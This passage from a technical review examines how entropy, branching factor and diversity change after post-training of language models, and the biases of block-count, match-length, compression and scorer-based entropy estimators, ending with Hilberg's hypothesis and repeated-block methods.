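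Cheng and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. They used 100 prompts per task and drew 100 outputs per prompt at temperature 1, keeping only the 100 most likely tokens at each step and stopping at 4,000 tokens. The tuned version had a lower branching factor than the base version in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. In the table, total entropy is in nats, and the approximate lengths are total entropy divided by token-weighted entropy.

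| Model and task | Branching factor, base → tuned | Total entropy, base → tuned | Average length in tokens, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, mathematics | 1.23 → 1.16 | 55.7 → 40.5 | 270 → 260 |
| Qwen3, stories | 4.03 → 2.11 | 445 → 454 | 350 → 550 |
| Llama 3.1, stories | 8.24 → 3.07 | 1,320 → 471 | 660 → 440 |
| Gemma 3, stories | 8.68 → 2.16 | 692 → 892 | 330 → 1,120 |

Gemma's branching factor on stories fell by three quarters, but its total entropy rose by 29 per cent because its stories became more than three times as long. Llama's branching factor also fell and its stories became shorter, so its total entropy fell.

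The rise for Gemma is not robust. It shrank to 4.4 per cent, with a standard error of 6.8, when Cheng and colleagues kept the 5,000 most likely tokens instead of 100. Keeping only 100 had hidden much of the base model's entropy but hardly any of the tuned model's. On stories, the base model's branching factor went from 8.68 to 12.0, while the tuned model's went from 2.16 to 2.20. The same change turned the total for Qwen3 from a 2 per cent rise into a 25 per cent fall.

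The prompt also affects total entropy. Base models often continued a request as if it were a passage, adding a short fragment where the tuned model wrote a full story. When Cheng and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, total entropy fell after tuning in all 12 comparisons, including by 46 per cent for Gemma's stories. The short examples made the tuned models write less, while the base models often went on to generate more questions and answers. Total entropy therefore depends partly on when a model stops, which the prompt can change without affecting the model's range of ideas.

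Length can distort measures of diversity too. A long text has to reuse common words, so its share of distinct phrases tends to be lower than that of a short one. A tuned model that writes longer answers can therefore look more repetitive by this measure even if it is no more repetitive at a given length. Cutting all outputs to the same length removes this problem, but it also excludes the later parts of long answers and any outputs shorter than that length.

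#### Whether longer outputs carry more entropy per token

For each prompt, Cheng and colleagues computed the correlation between an output's length and its average entropy per token. Tuning raised this correlation in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It rose from −0.41 to 0.61 for Qwen3 on coding, but only from −0.24 to −0.13 for Llama on stories. They take the increase to mean that the longer outputs of tuned models stay informative, while those of base models become redundant.

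A negative correlation could also arise if entropy is highest at the start of every output, because short outputs would then have higher averages even if no long output is redundant. A positive correlation on coding or mathematics could arise because a model produces longer outputs when it is uncertain how to solve a problem. The base models' negative correlations also depended on truncation. With 5,000 tokens kept, the correlation for base Llama on stories changed from −0.24 to 0.20. The direction of the change after tuning was more stable. It was still upward in 11 comparisons with this setting and in 9 with five worked examples.

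#### Entropy and differences in meaning

Cheng and colleagues then tested how well entropy per token predicts differences in meaning. For each prompt and model, they scored diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of the 100 outputs, which gave 2,400 data points. In a regression that controlled for length, task, prompt and model family, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy per token raised the log-odds of the diversity score by 0.688 for base models and by 2.011 for tuned models. They also found a steeper slope for tuned models when they used other embeddings, diversity measures and prompts.

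Cheng and colleagues describe this as tuned models turning uncertainty into variety more efficiently. But it may arise because the two groups cover different ranges of entropy. Tuned models mostly have low entropy, where a little more uncertainty could add a lot of variety, while base models mostly have high entropy, where the outputs may already differ so much that more uncertainty adds little. A single curve that rises steeply and then flattens could produce both slopes, even if tuning doesn't change how variety depends on entropy.

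A steeper slope also does not mean more diversity. At the average entropy per token, tuning lowered the diversity score by 0.325 on the same scale. Ignoring the length terms, the regression predicts less diversity after tuning wherever entropy is less than about a quarter of a standard deviation above the average. Most of the tuned models' average entropies were below that level.

### Why studies disagree about rising and falling entropy

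Cao and colleagues found that the entropy of base models rose over the course of the output, whereas Yang and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues found that it fell. All three groups tested models from the Llama 3 family at temperature 1, so the disagreement can't be due to model family or temperature and probably comes from other differences in sampling and measurement.

The most important difference is likely to be truncation. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, and they attribute the rise to rare tokens that send a text off course. Top-p and top-k sampling remove the rarest tokens, so they should often prevent this. They also lower the measured entropy directly. Suppose the top token has probability 0.9 and 1,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The full distribution has an entropy of 1.47 bits and a branching factor of about 2.8. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only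 the top token, which reduces the branching factor to 1.

The groups also started measuring at different points. Cao and colleagues used human-written openings, so they probably missed much of the early fall in entropy. The other two groups measured from the first token after the prompt, when it is often still unclear what kind of text a base model will produce. Entropy could fall over the first hundred tokens as the context becomes clear and rise later as errors build up, in which case each group would have measured a different part of the same curve.

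Running averages can hide the later rise in entropy. Cheng and colleagues plotted, at each position, the average entropy of all tokens up to that point. Suppose entropy is 4 bits for the first 50 tokens, drops to 2 and then climbs steadily to 2.5 by token 1,000. The running average keeps falling until about token 620, although entropy has been rising since token 50. This problem does not affect Yang and colleagues' results in the same way, because they computed the branching factor over successive groups of five tokens and then smoothed the curve.

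At late positions, Cheng and colleagues' curves include only outputs that have not yet finished. If half of a model's outputs have 4 bits per token and end after 100 tokens, and the other half have 2 bits per token and end after 1,000, the average drops from 3 bits to 2 at token 101, even though no output has become more predictable. The negative correlations between length and entropy in base models suggest that this selection contributed to the fall. In tuned models with a positive correlation, selection would push the curve upwards and could make a real fall look flat.

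A direct test would run one base model on the same openings with and without truncation and plot the entropy at each position separately. Computing every point on the curve from the same set of long outputs would keep the mix of outputs constant, but the result would then describe only outputs that reach that length.

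## Estimating the entropy rate from text alone, and the biases of the estimates

Measuring a model's own entropy requires the probability of every token it generated. Companies that sell access to a model often reveal few or none of these probabilities, and human text doesn't come with any. Measuring human, base-model and tuned-model text in the same way therefore requires working from the text alone. The four main methods are counting short blocks, measuring how far passages repeat, compressing the text, and scoring it with a separate language model. The errors of each method can be larger than the effect of post-training, and they can differ between base and tuned text.

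### Counting blocks

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, applies the definition of block entropy directly. Count how often each block $b$ of $w$ symbols occurs, treat its share of all blocks as its probability $\hat p(b)$, and compute

$$\hat H_w=-\sum_b \hat p(b)\log_2\hat p(b).$$

Either $\hat H_w/w$ or the difference $\hat H_w-\hat H_{w-1}$ then estimates the entropy rate. For a fixed $w$, more text brings $\hat H_w$ closer to the true block entropy. For the estimates to approach the entropy rate, the blocks must also get longer, and the amount of text must grow much faster than the block length.

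Short blocks make the estimate of the entropy rate too high because they miss longer dependencies, while too little text makes it too low. *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series* (Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock, 2008) notes that the error from too little text is always negative on average. The probabilities are estimated from the same sample they are then used to score, so they fit it better than the true probabilities would.

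Suppose a source picks words independently from 10,000 equally likely ones. Its entropy is $\log_2 10{,}000=13.29$ bits per word. An estimate from the word frequencies in a sample of 5,000 words cannot exceed $\log_2 5{,}000=12.29$ bits, even if every word in the sample is different. Some words repeat by chance, so the estimate averages about 11.83 bits.

The Miller–Madow correction adds back the leading part of this error. For $M$ possible words and $N$ observations, it is

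$$\frac{M-1}{2N}\text{ nats},\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{M-1}{2N\ln 2}\text{ bits}.$$

Since $M$ is unknown, researchers use the number of different words in the sample. In the sample of 5,000, this is about 3,935, so the correction adds 0.57 bits and the estimate rises to 12.40, still 0.89 bits too low. With 100,000 words, the correction raises the estimate from 13.21 bits to about the true value of 13.29. The correction is therefore most accurate when the bias is already small. Schürmann and Grassberger (1996), in *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences*, show that the next term depends on the probabilities of the rarest blocks, which nobody can estimate reliably from the same sample. The formula also assumes independent draws, but neighbouring blocks in a text overlap.

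Undersampling can hide a loss of variety. If a second source uses only 1,000 equally likely words, its entropy is 9.97 bits, 3.32 bits below the first. With 5,000 words from each source, the plug-in estimates are about 11.83 bits for the first and 9.82 for the second, so the apparent difference is only 2.0 bits. The estimate is further below the true value for the richer source because the same amount of text covers less of its vocabulary.

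Schürmann and Grassberger applied the method to about 70 million characters of English, including the Bible, Shakespeare and *Moby-Dick*. They reduced the text to 26 letters and a space. The table gives $\hat H_w-\hat H_{w-1}$ in bits per character. The values in the third column use a more elaborate correction with the same leading term as Miller–Madow, and those in the fourth are extrapolated to unlimited text at the same block length.

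| Block length | Plug-in | Corrected | Unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.075 | 4.075 | 4.075 |
| 2 | 3.316 | 3.316 | 3.316 |
| 3 | 2.734 | 2.734 | 2.734 |
| 4 | 2.256 | 2.257 | 2.257 |
| 5 | 1.944 | 1.947 | 1.949 |
| 6 | 1.762 | 1.773 | 1.781 |

At six characters, undersampling is still slight, but the value is far above the usual estimates of about 1 bit because six characters is barely one word. Schürmann and Grassberger thought the method would need much more text to be reliable at seven characters.

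### Measuring repeated passages

Match-length estimators avoid fixing a block length. At each position $i$, find the longest passage starting there that also starts somewhere in the preceding $n_i$ symbols. Let $L_i$ be its length plus one. A passage with probability $p$ turns up about once in every $1/p$ symbols, so a search through $n$ symbols should find passages with probabilities down to about $1/n$. A typical passage of length $L$ has a probability of about $2^{-hL}$, where $h$ is the entropy rate. Setting this equal to $1/n$ gives $L\approx(\log_2 n)/h$. Averaging over $k$ positions gives two estimators:

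$$\hat H=\left[\frac1k\sum_i\frac{L_i}{\log_2 n_i}\right]^{-1},\qquad \tilde H=\frac1k\sum_i\frac{\log_2 n_i}{L_i}.$$

The string ABRACADABRA is short enough to work through by hand, starting at the third letter:

| Letters before | Text from here | Longest earlier match | $L$ | $(\log_2 n)/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | RACADABRA | none | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | ACADABRA | A | 2 | 0.79 |
| 4 | CADABRA | none | 1 | 2.00 |
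| 5 | ADABRA | A | 2 | 1.16 |
| 6 | DABRA | none | 1 | 2.58 |
| 7 | ABRA | ABRA | 5 | 0.56 |

The average of the last column is $\tilde H=1.35$ bits per letter. The other formula gives $\hat H=1.04$ from the same matches. Neither estimate is reliable for such a short string. The match in the last row also reaches the end of the text and might have continued, so a real calculation needs extra text after the last position it uses.

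Gao and colleagues prove that $\hat H$ is never larger than $\tilde H$, and that $\tilde H$ converges to the entropy rate for any stationary, ergodic source with a finite alphabet. Their convergence proof for $\hat H$ also requires that, after some fixed number of steps, every symbol has at least a minimum chance of appearing, whatever came before.

The estimates converge slowly and can be too low or too high. For a fair coin, whose true entropy rate is 1 bit per symbol, $L$ averages about $\log_2 n+1.33$, so the first estimator gives about 0.88 bits when it searches 1,000 symbols and 0.94 when it searches a million. In English the estimate can be too high, because a match ends once the passage has a surprisal of about $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 20 bits for a search through a million characters. The last column of Schürmann and Grassberger's table adds up to about 16 bits for six characters,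 so a typical match should end after roughly ten. The estimate largely misses dependencies that run further.

In simulations on binary sources, Gao and colleagues found that bias caused more error than random variation for every method they tried. The match-length estimators often did no better than the plug-in estimator. The most accurate method was context-tree weighting, which averages predictions based on many context lengths.

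### Compressing the text

A compressor turns $n$ characters into a file of $R$ bits, which gives an estimate of

$$r(n)=\frac{R}{n}.$$

No lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy, so the estimate is biased upward. A compressor is called universal if $r(n)$ converges to the entropy rate for every stationary, ergodic source. Common compressors are often not universal because they limit how far back they search. For example, gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes.

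Compressors of the Lempel–Ziv family, including gzip, replace repeated passages with references to earlier copies. PPM (prediction by partial matching) works more like a language model. It looks at the last few characters, counts which characters followed them earlier in the text, and turns the counts into probabilities for the next character. If that context is new, it uses a shorter one. The compressed file is about as long as the sum of the characters' surprisals.

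*Entropy Rate Estimates for Natural Language* (Takahira, Tanaka-Ishii and Dębowski, 2016) compared several compression programs on simulated coin flips, whose entropy rate is exactly 1 bit per flip. The PPM estimate practically reached 1 bit, while the Lempel–Ziv estimates stayed well above it. This agrees with the theory that the excess shrinks like $1/\log n$ for Lempel–Ziv and like $(\log n)/n$ for PPM. PPM also compressed the *Wall Street Journal* best, though it converged much more slowly than on coin flips.

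On single documents of a few hundred words, compression mostly measures exact repetition, because the text is too short for the program to learn the general patterns of English. This caveat applies to *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026), which used gzip to compare human and model continuations of the same human-written openings. Among documents of 466 to 489 words, model text compressed better on average, although its word-frequency entropy was broadly similar to that of human text. The gap grew after about 20 sentences, as model text became steadily more compressible and human text did not.

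Their data included base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Tuning moved the statistics closer to the human ones. This can be compatible with the drop in entropy that other researchers measured from the models' own probabilities, because a tuned model's output may be almost entirely predictable and still contain little repetition within a text, as with the model that has 16 fixed stories. A base model may have many options at each step and still sometimes fall into loops.

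Whether human or model text is less compressible also depends on the kind of text. Hadad and colleagues compared posts on Reddit with posts on Moltbook, a platform whose users are AI agents. The agents' posts were slightly less compressible than the human ones for most of the short text lengths they tested.

### Extrapolating to infinite length

Since compression rates keep falling as texts grow, Takahira and colleagues measured the rate at many lengths and fitted a curve to estimate where it would end. They used 20 corpora in six languages, the largest with 7.8 gigabytes of text. Two of the curves they tried were

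$$r(n)=An^{\beta-1}+h\qquad\text{and}\qquad r(n)=\exp\!\left(An^{\beta-1}+h'\right).$$

Because $\beta$ is less than 1, the power of $n$ goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the first curve approaches $h$ and the second approaches $e^{h'}$. The power law reflects the slow growth of block entropy, for which *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives an exponent of about 0.8.

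For the *Wall Street Journal*, the first curve gave an entropy rate of 1.32 bits per character and the second gave 1.061. Takahira and colleagues preferred the second because it fitted the observed points better, with an error of 0.0081 against 0.0130, and also had the smaller average error across all the corpora. They found that its estimates stabilized once they used around a billion characters.

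However, a better fit at observed lengths is only weak evidence about unobserved lengths. With the reported average exponents, halving the first curve's remaining distance to its limit takes about 27 times as much text. For the second curve, halving the distance on a logarithmic scale takes about 390 times as much. The choice of curve changed the *Wall Street Journal* result by 0.26 bits, far more than the 0.03 bits per character difference between GPT-5's prose and human books in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*.

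Extrapolation is even riskier when comparing base and tuned models, because the measured rates for the two kinds of text may decrease with length along curves of different shapes. Few experiments generate a billion characters from each model. Comparing the measured rates at the same length requires no assumption about the curves' shapes, but it doesn't estimate the entropy rate itself.

### Scoring with another model

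The fourth method uses a trained language model $S$ and divides the total surprisal of a text by its number of characters $n$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\log_2 S(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Over long texts, the scorer's cross-entropy per character exceeds the entropy rate by the source's KL divergence per character from the scorer. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues obtained 1.75 bits per character with a model that predicted each word from the two before it. Later models give values near 1 bit because they predict better. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019), Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii argue for returning to human guessing because computational estimates in general depend on how well the model predicts.

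Good scorers can agree closely on human text. Three of the four models tested by Scheibner and colleagues gave almost identical surprisals on web text with more than 1,000 characters of context, but they differed considerably with fewer than 100, so the choice of scorer matters more for short answers. Scheibner and colleagues converted their results to per-character values because a token covered between four and five characters, depending on the model and the text. At 4 bits per token, that range alone would change the result from 1.0 to 0.8 bits per character.

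A scorer may also have seen well-known human texts during training, which would make human writing look too predictable. Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC articles partly to test models on news published after the models were trained.

Hidden prompts cause another error. If $Y$ is the text and $X$ the prompt, then

$$H(Y)=H(Y\mid X)+I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is the information that the text contains about the prompt. A scorer that sees only the text estimates the left-hand side or something larger, whereas a model's own probabilities give $H(Y\mid X)$. If someone picks from 1,000 known prompts, the difference is at most 10 bits per answer, which is tiny for a long text. If each prompt contains a different article to summarise, it could be hundreds of bits. A tuned model that follows its prompt closely could then appear to have more entropy than a base model that ignores it.

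Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of the prompt affects such scores in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*. They had a tuned OLMo model either continue the opening of a human text or follow an instruction that contained the same opening. On news articles, the text's surprisal under a scoring model hardly changed, but the average entropy of a scorer's predictions and the divergence between two scorers both fell. The last two statistics can therefore shift when only the prompt changes.

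### Essays by 18 models

Scharringhausen's estimates of 0.618 for model text, 0.716 for written English and 1.255 for spoken English come from block counts. He used contexts of up to six symbols and fitted a curve of the form

$$f(x)=a\,e^{-bx}+c$$

to the conditional entropies, taking $c$ as the entropy rate. The comparison depends heavily on how he counted, fitted and chose the texts.

Montemurro and Zanette (2011), in *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, used match lengths to estimate an average of 5.7 bits per word for English texts. This supports the suspicion that Scharringhausen's unit is the character, since 0.716 bits per character would be about 4.3 bits per word. His paper does not settle which unit he used, because its reference for the code leads to a LaTeX manual.

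When the symbols are characters, the final estimate depends heavily on the curve used to extrapolate from the data. Schürmann and Grassberger's plug-in value for English at six characters was 1.762 bits. Fitting Scharringhausen's curve to their six plug-in values gives a limit of about 1.1 bits, and leaving out the sixth value lowers it to about 0.8. Adding one block length therefore changes the estimate by more than twice the 0.098 gap between model text and written English. An exponential curve also levels off quickly, but compression results for English suggest that conditional entropy declines much more slowly.

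Undersampling can explain the impossible negative values. At a temperature of 1.5, one of his two groups of models produced only 140,000 words, or roughly 840,000 characters. Suppose this text were completely random, with 45 equally likely characters and a true entropy of 5.49 bits per character. With so few blocks in the sample, the estimated block entropy cannot exceed $\log_2 840{,}000=19.7$ bits, and it nearly reaches that limit for blocks of four characters. The plug-in estimates for blocks of one to six characters would be about 5.5, 5.5, 5.4, 3.1, 0.2 and 0 bits. An exponential curve fitted to such a steep fall can easily end below zero, so the most random text could receive the lowest entropy estimate.

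The other group produced 10.6 million words at that temperature and still got a negative value. More text only delays the problem, because 45 characters can form 8.3 billion different six-character blocks. Ordinary English uses a small fraction of these blocks, but garbled text uses many more.

At lower temperatures, the estimates barely moved:

| Temperature | Mistral models | Models on the Blablador server |
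|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.450 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 0.433 | 0.549 |
| 0.7 | 0.463 | 0.587 |
| 1.0 | 0.475 | 0.571 |

A sensitive estimator should usually give higher values as temperature rises. Here the changes are small and not consistently upward. This may be partly because tuned models put so much probability on one token at most steps that temperature has little effect on their text. But if a method hardly responds to a known change in randomness, we can't be very confident in a difference of similar size that it finds between models and people.

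Pooling also changes the comparison. The value for all models combined at temperatures up to 1.0 is 0.618, which is higher than the value for any separate group in the table. A mixture of sources looks less predictable when the context is too short to show which source produced the text, and a larger sample suffers less from undersampling. The human corpus is also a mixture, drawn from many authors and genres. Its value exceeds those of the separate model groups by 0.129 to 0.283, but exceeds the pooled value by only 0.098.

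The choice of texts could account for even more. Each prompt asked for an essay about an item from one of six lists, such as countries, capitals, mammals and physical constants. The lists had 1,073 entries, of which 251 were European apples. Hundreds of essays on such similar subjects are likely to repeat words and phrases whoever writes them. Human essays about the same items would be a fairer baseline. The human estimates also vary widely with the kind of text, since spoken and written English differ by 0.539, more than five times the gap between written English and the pooled models.

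### Biases in comparisons of base and tuned models

Even a good estimator can favour one side of a comparison. The clearest case is a scoring model that is closer to one of the two models. Suppose a base source repeats its last symbol 80 per cent of the time and a tuned source repeats it 90 per cent of the time. Their entropy rates are 0.722 and 0.469 bits, a drop of 0.253. The measured drop depends on the scorer:

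| Scorer | Base text | Tuned text | Apparent drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each source scores its own text | 0.722 | 0.469 | 0.253 |
| Base source | 0.722 | 0.522 | 0.200 |
| Tuned source | 0.786 | 0.469 | 0.317 |

The order can also reverse. If the tuned source switched symbols 90 per cent of the time, its entropy would still be 0.469 bits, but the tuned text would have a surprisal of 2.12 bits under the base source. A scorer from an unrelated family has no built-in bias towards either model, but it may have been trained on tuned models' output from the web, so using several scorers is safer than using one.

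Joining answers into one file causes a different problem, because the estimate then also depends on how much the answers repeat each other. Suppose every 500-word answer ends with the same 100-word paragraph. The answers look normal when measured separately, but in a joined file a compressor can store the paragraph once and refer back to it, which lowers the rate by almost 20 per cent. Both estimates are correct, but the joined one includes diversity across samples as well as variation within each text. It also depends on how far back the compressor can search, so gzip will find a repeat in the next answer but miss one a hundred answers later.

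Tuned models often write headings, lists and bold text, and base models may leave fragments of web code in their output. This markup adds new symbols but also repeats in regular patterns, so it can push the estimate up or down. Hadad and colleagues removed markup, links and emojis from the social media posts. Reducing text to letters and spaces also discards paragraph breaks and punctuation, which post-training may have changed. Estimating the entropy rate with and without markup shows how much of a difference comes from formatting.

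The choice of unit can determine which model has the higher entropy rate. Suppose two models both write text with 6 bits of entropy per word. If one averages 5 characters per word, counting the space, and the other averages 6, their rates are 1.2 and 1.0 bits per character. Both units are valid, but reporting only one could make a difference in word length look like a difference in predictability.

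Finally, these estimators assume that text is stationary, but entropy is often highest at the start of an output. A tuned model that writes longer answers can therefore appear more predictable just because of their length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) controls for length by cutting each model's summary of an article to the length of the shortest one.

Some researchers rearrange the text to make it closer to stationary. *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure* put the verses of each book in random order before estimating entropy. Takahira and colleagues shuffled whole documents, which smoothed out jumps when the topic changed and raised the estimate for the *Wall Street Journal* by only about 1 per cent. Shuffling is reasonable for estimating a single entropy rate for a language, but in a study of post-training it removes any change in organisation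 at scales larger than the shuffled pieces.

### Checking an estimator against known entropy

Text-only estimators can be checked on text from models with open weights, but not on human text, because a model's entropy can be computed from its own probabilities. Cheng and colleagues proved that their sampling estimate of total entropy is consistent up to a chosen maximum length. A researcher can therefore generate text, record the next-token entropies, divide their total by the number of characters, and run a text-only estimator on the same text for comparison.

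The entropy estimated from text and the entropy recorded during generation must describe the same distribution. The recorded entropies are conditional on the prompt, so the simplest test uses one prompt for all samples. The recorded entropies should also reflect any temperature change and truncation. Different token sequences can produce the same characters, so the entropy of the text may be slightly lower than that of the tokens.

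An estimator can rank two models' entropy rates correctly and still give the wrong size for the difference. Suppose the true rates are 0.9 bits per character for a base model and 0.45 for its tuned version, but a compressor gives 2.1 and 1.9. The estimated fall is then about 10 per cent, while the true fall is 50 per cent. Repeating the test at several temperatures would show how the estimate relates to the true rate over a wider range.

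A stricter test adjusts the temperature until both models have the same true entropy per character, then runs the text-only estimator on text from each. If the estimates differ, the difference comes from something other than entropy, such as vocabulary or formatting. Its size shows how large a difference the estimator can produce when the true entropies are equal.

Testing an estimator on artificial sources is an easier first check. Gao and colleagues simulated many binary processes, and Schürmann and Grassberger used a chaotic system whose entropy they could calculate independently. In that system, estimates from long blocks and small samples were too low even after correction. But an estimator that works on such sources may fail on language, which has a much larger alphabet and longer dependencies.

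Another reference point is the entropy of the text after its words are shuffled. Shuffling destroys word order but keeps the word frequencies, so this entropy can be calculated from those frequencies. For English, Montemurro and Zanette found 9.1 bits per word after shuffling and 5.7 before, so word order accounted for 3.4 bits. This works only for texts long enough to give reliable frequencies. The frequencies in a 500-word answer cannot give more than $\log_2 500=8.97$ bits per word, which is already below the 9.1 found for English.

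If a gap between the base and tuned models remains after shuffling the words, at least part of it comes from word frequencies, whereas a gap that disappears came from word order. Shuffling whole sentences tests for longer-range order, but Takahira and colleagues found that PPM compression gave almost the same rate on large samples of the *Wall Street Journal* after they shuffled the sentences, because most short character sequences survived. A study that relied on PPM could therefore miss a change in how tuned models arrange their sentences.

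## Repeated passages and the growth of entropy with block length

The entropy rate describes a source only in the limit of infinitely long text. Two sources can have the same rate even if one needs much more context before the uncertainty about its next symbol falls to that rate. Post-training could therefore leave the entropy rate unchanged but alter how often a long story returns to earlier names and phrases, which could affect how block entropy grows with block length.

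### Splitting block entropy in two

The entropy of a block of $m$ symbols has a part that grows in proportion to $m$ and a remainder that grows more slowly:

$$H_m=hm+G(m),\qquad \frac{G(m)}{m}\to0.$$

For the sticky source, which repeats its last symbol 90 per cent of the time, $H_m=0.469m+0.531$. The remainder is 0.531 bits at every length.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, show that the remainder measures memory. The information that a block of length $m$ gives about the next $k$ symbols is

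$$H_m+H_k-H_{m+k}=G(m)+G(k)-G(m+k).$$

The linear parts cancel, and as $k$ grows, the right-hand side approaches $G(m)$. $G(m)$ is therefore the information that $m$ symbols give about the whole future of the text.

If the remainder is bounded, the past can give at most a fixed amount of information about the future. In the sticky source, the last symbol gives all of that information.

A logarithmic remainder arises when a fixed number of unknown quantities can be estimated more and more precisely as the text gets longer. Suppose each text records the flips of a different coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After $m$ flips, the remainder grows like $\tfrac12\log_2 m$. It is about 2.7 bits after 100 flips and 6.0 after 10,000. Each further unknown quantity of this kind would add another $\tfrac12\log_2 m$.

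With a power-law remainder, there is always much more to learn about the source. Dębowski illustrates this with a toy source called the Santa Fe process. Each token is a number together with a bit. The source picks numbers independently, with higher numbers increasingly rare, and each number has its own bit, set once by a coin flip. The bit is unpredictable the first time its number appears and fully predictable afterwards. The remainder is therefore the expected count of different numbers so far, which grows as a power of the length. A source that emitted only the numbers would have the same entropy rate but no remainder.

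Plots of total block entropy can hide these differences. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbours always influenced each other with the same strength. In the second, that strength changed at random every 400,000 spins. The third also had random changes, but its spins influenced each other over long distances. Block entropy looked like a straight line for all three. After the researchers subtracted the linear part, the remainder was constant for the first chain, logarithmic for the second and a power law for the third.

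### Hilberg's hypothesis

Shannon thought his guessing experiments suggested that the entropy of the next letter levelled off at around 100 letters of context. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg argued that the same data fitted an entropy that kept falling in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of letters of context. Block entropy would then grow like $\sqrt m$, and the entropy rate of language would be zero. His evidence covered blocks of only about 100 characters.

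Later researchers kept the power law but allowed a linear part as well:

$$A^-m^{\beta}\le H_m-hm\le A^+m^{\beta},\qquad 0<\beta<1.$$

This version, often called the relaxed Hilberg hypothesis, is compatible with any entropy rate and has much better support than Hilberg's original claim. Dębowski reports a $\beta$ of about 0.8, obtained by compressing corpora of billions of tokens with PPM. The value varies little across languages and writing systems.

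Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, found a similar result when they used base language models to estimate how much information one part of a text gives about the next. In old books and Wikipedia, this information grew as a power of length over thousands of tokens. For parts of unequal length, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. Chen and colleagues expect the true values to be higher because models capture distant dependencies imperfectly.

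*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast next-token entropy falls with context. It reports exponents of 0.265 for Wikipedia and 0.325 for TinyStories, which correspond to values of $\beta$ of about 0.74 and 0.68. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so text from tuned models can also follow a power law, at least over the few tens of tokens measured. The difference between the exponents is weak evidence about post-training, because simple stories and encyclopaedia articles would probably have different exponents whoever wrote them.

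The estimator can also produce a false power law. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) notes that a Lempel–Ziv code gives rough power-law growth even for a source with a fixed number of parameters, whose true remainder is logarithmic. Another code distinguished such a source from natural language.

Researchers have not settled whether the entropy rate of language is above zero. Dębowski (2016), in *Maximal Repetition and Zero Entropy Rate*, judged that the evidence overwhelmingly favoured a rate of about 1 bit per character. More recently, Scheibner and colleagues found that their results on web text were consistent with a rate of zero, though entropy fell much more slowly than shorter contexts would suggest. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) attributes the slow fall to a reader's remaining uncertainty about the grammar behind the text. Dębowski (2025) derives a power-law remainder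 for sources like the Santa Fe process, but leaves open what would cause one in real language.

The estimates approach their limit so slowly that more data may not establish its value soon. Comparing human and model text at the same block lengths avoids this problem.

### From repeated blocks to entropy growth

*Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) makes such a comparison by counting repeated passages. The method needs only the text and has four steps.

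**Counting repeats.** A text of $n$ characters contains $T_m=n-m+1$ overlapping blocks of length $m$. If $K_m$ of them are different, the number of repeats is

$$D_m=T_m-K_m.$$

The word "banana" has five blocks of length 2: ba, an, na, an and na. Three are distinct and two are repeats, so $D_2=2$. In *The Hermit of Far End*, a novel of about 587,000 characters, repeats occur in blocks of up to nearly 60 characters. When the characters are randomly shuffled, repeats disappear at much shorter lengths.

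**Linking repeats to entropy.** Longer texts contain more repeats, so the raw counts are hard to compare. If block $w$ has probability $p_w$, the expected number of repeats is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[D_m]\approx\sum_w\left(\frac{T_m^2p_w^2}{2}-\frac{T_m^3p_w^3}{6}+\cdots\right).$$

The count therefore depends on sums of squares, cubes and higher powers of the probabilities. Rényi entropies are functions of the same sums:

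$$H_\alpha(m)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_w p_w^\alpha.$$

At order $\alpha=2$, the sum is the chance that two independently drawn blocks are the same. Higher orders give more weight to common blocks. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes Shannon entropy. Tanaka-Ishii uses orders 2, 3 and 4, estimates each probability from the block's frequency, and leaves out blocks that appear fewer than $\alpha$ times.

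**Correcting for finite length.** A text contains only a fraction of the long blocks that its source could produce. Tanaka-Ishii imagines $S_m$ equally likely blocks, each appearing $\lambda_m=T_m/S_m$ times on average. The share of repeats gives $\lambda_m$, which then gives the correction for order 2:

$$\frac{D_m}{T_m}=1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda_m}}{\lambda_m},\qquad \log_2S_m=H_2(m)+\log_2\!\left(1+\frac1{\lambda_m}\right).$$

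If 36.8 per cent of blocks are repeats, for example, $\lambda_m$ is 1 and the correction adds 1 bit.

This step, as the paper describes it, seems to correct too much. The formula is for an entropy estimate that includes blocks that appear once, but the paper's estimate leaves them out, which already removes much of the bias. At $\lambda_m=0.1$, the estimate without single occurrences is about 1 bit too low, yet the correction adds 3.5 bits. The excess grows as repeats become rarer, which makes the curve too steep at long block lengths. This could exaggerate a difference in repetition between human and model text, but it could not create one if the repeat counts were identical.

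**Fitting two growth laws.** The last step fits the corrected values with a power law and with a power of the logarithm:

$$\log_2S_m\propto m^\beta\qquad\text{or}\qquad\log_2S_m\propto(\log_2m)^\gamma.$$

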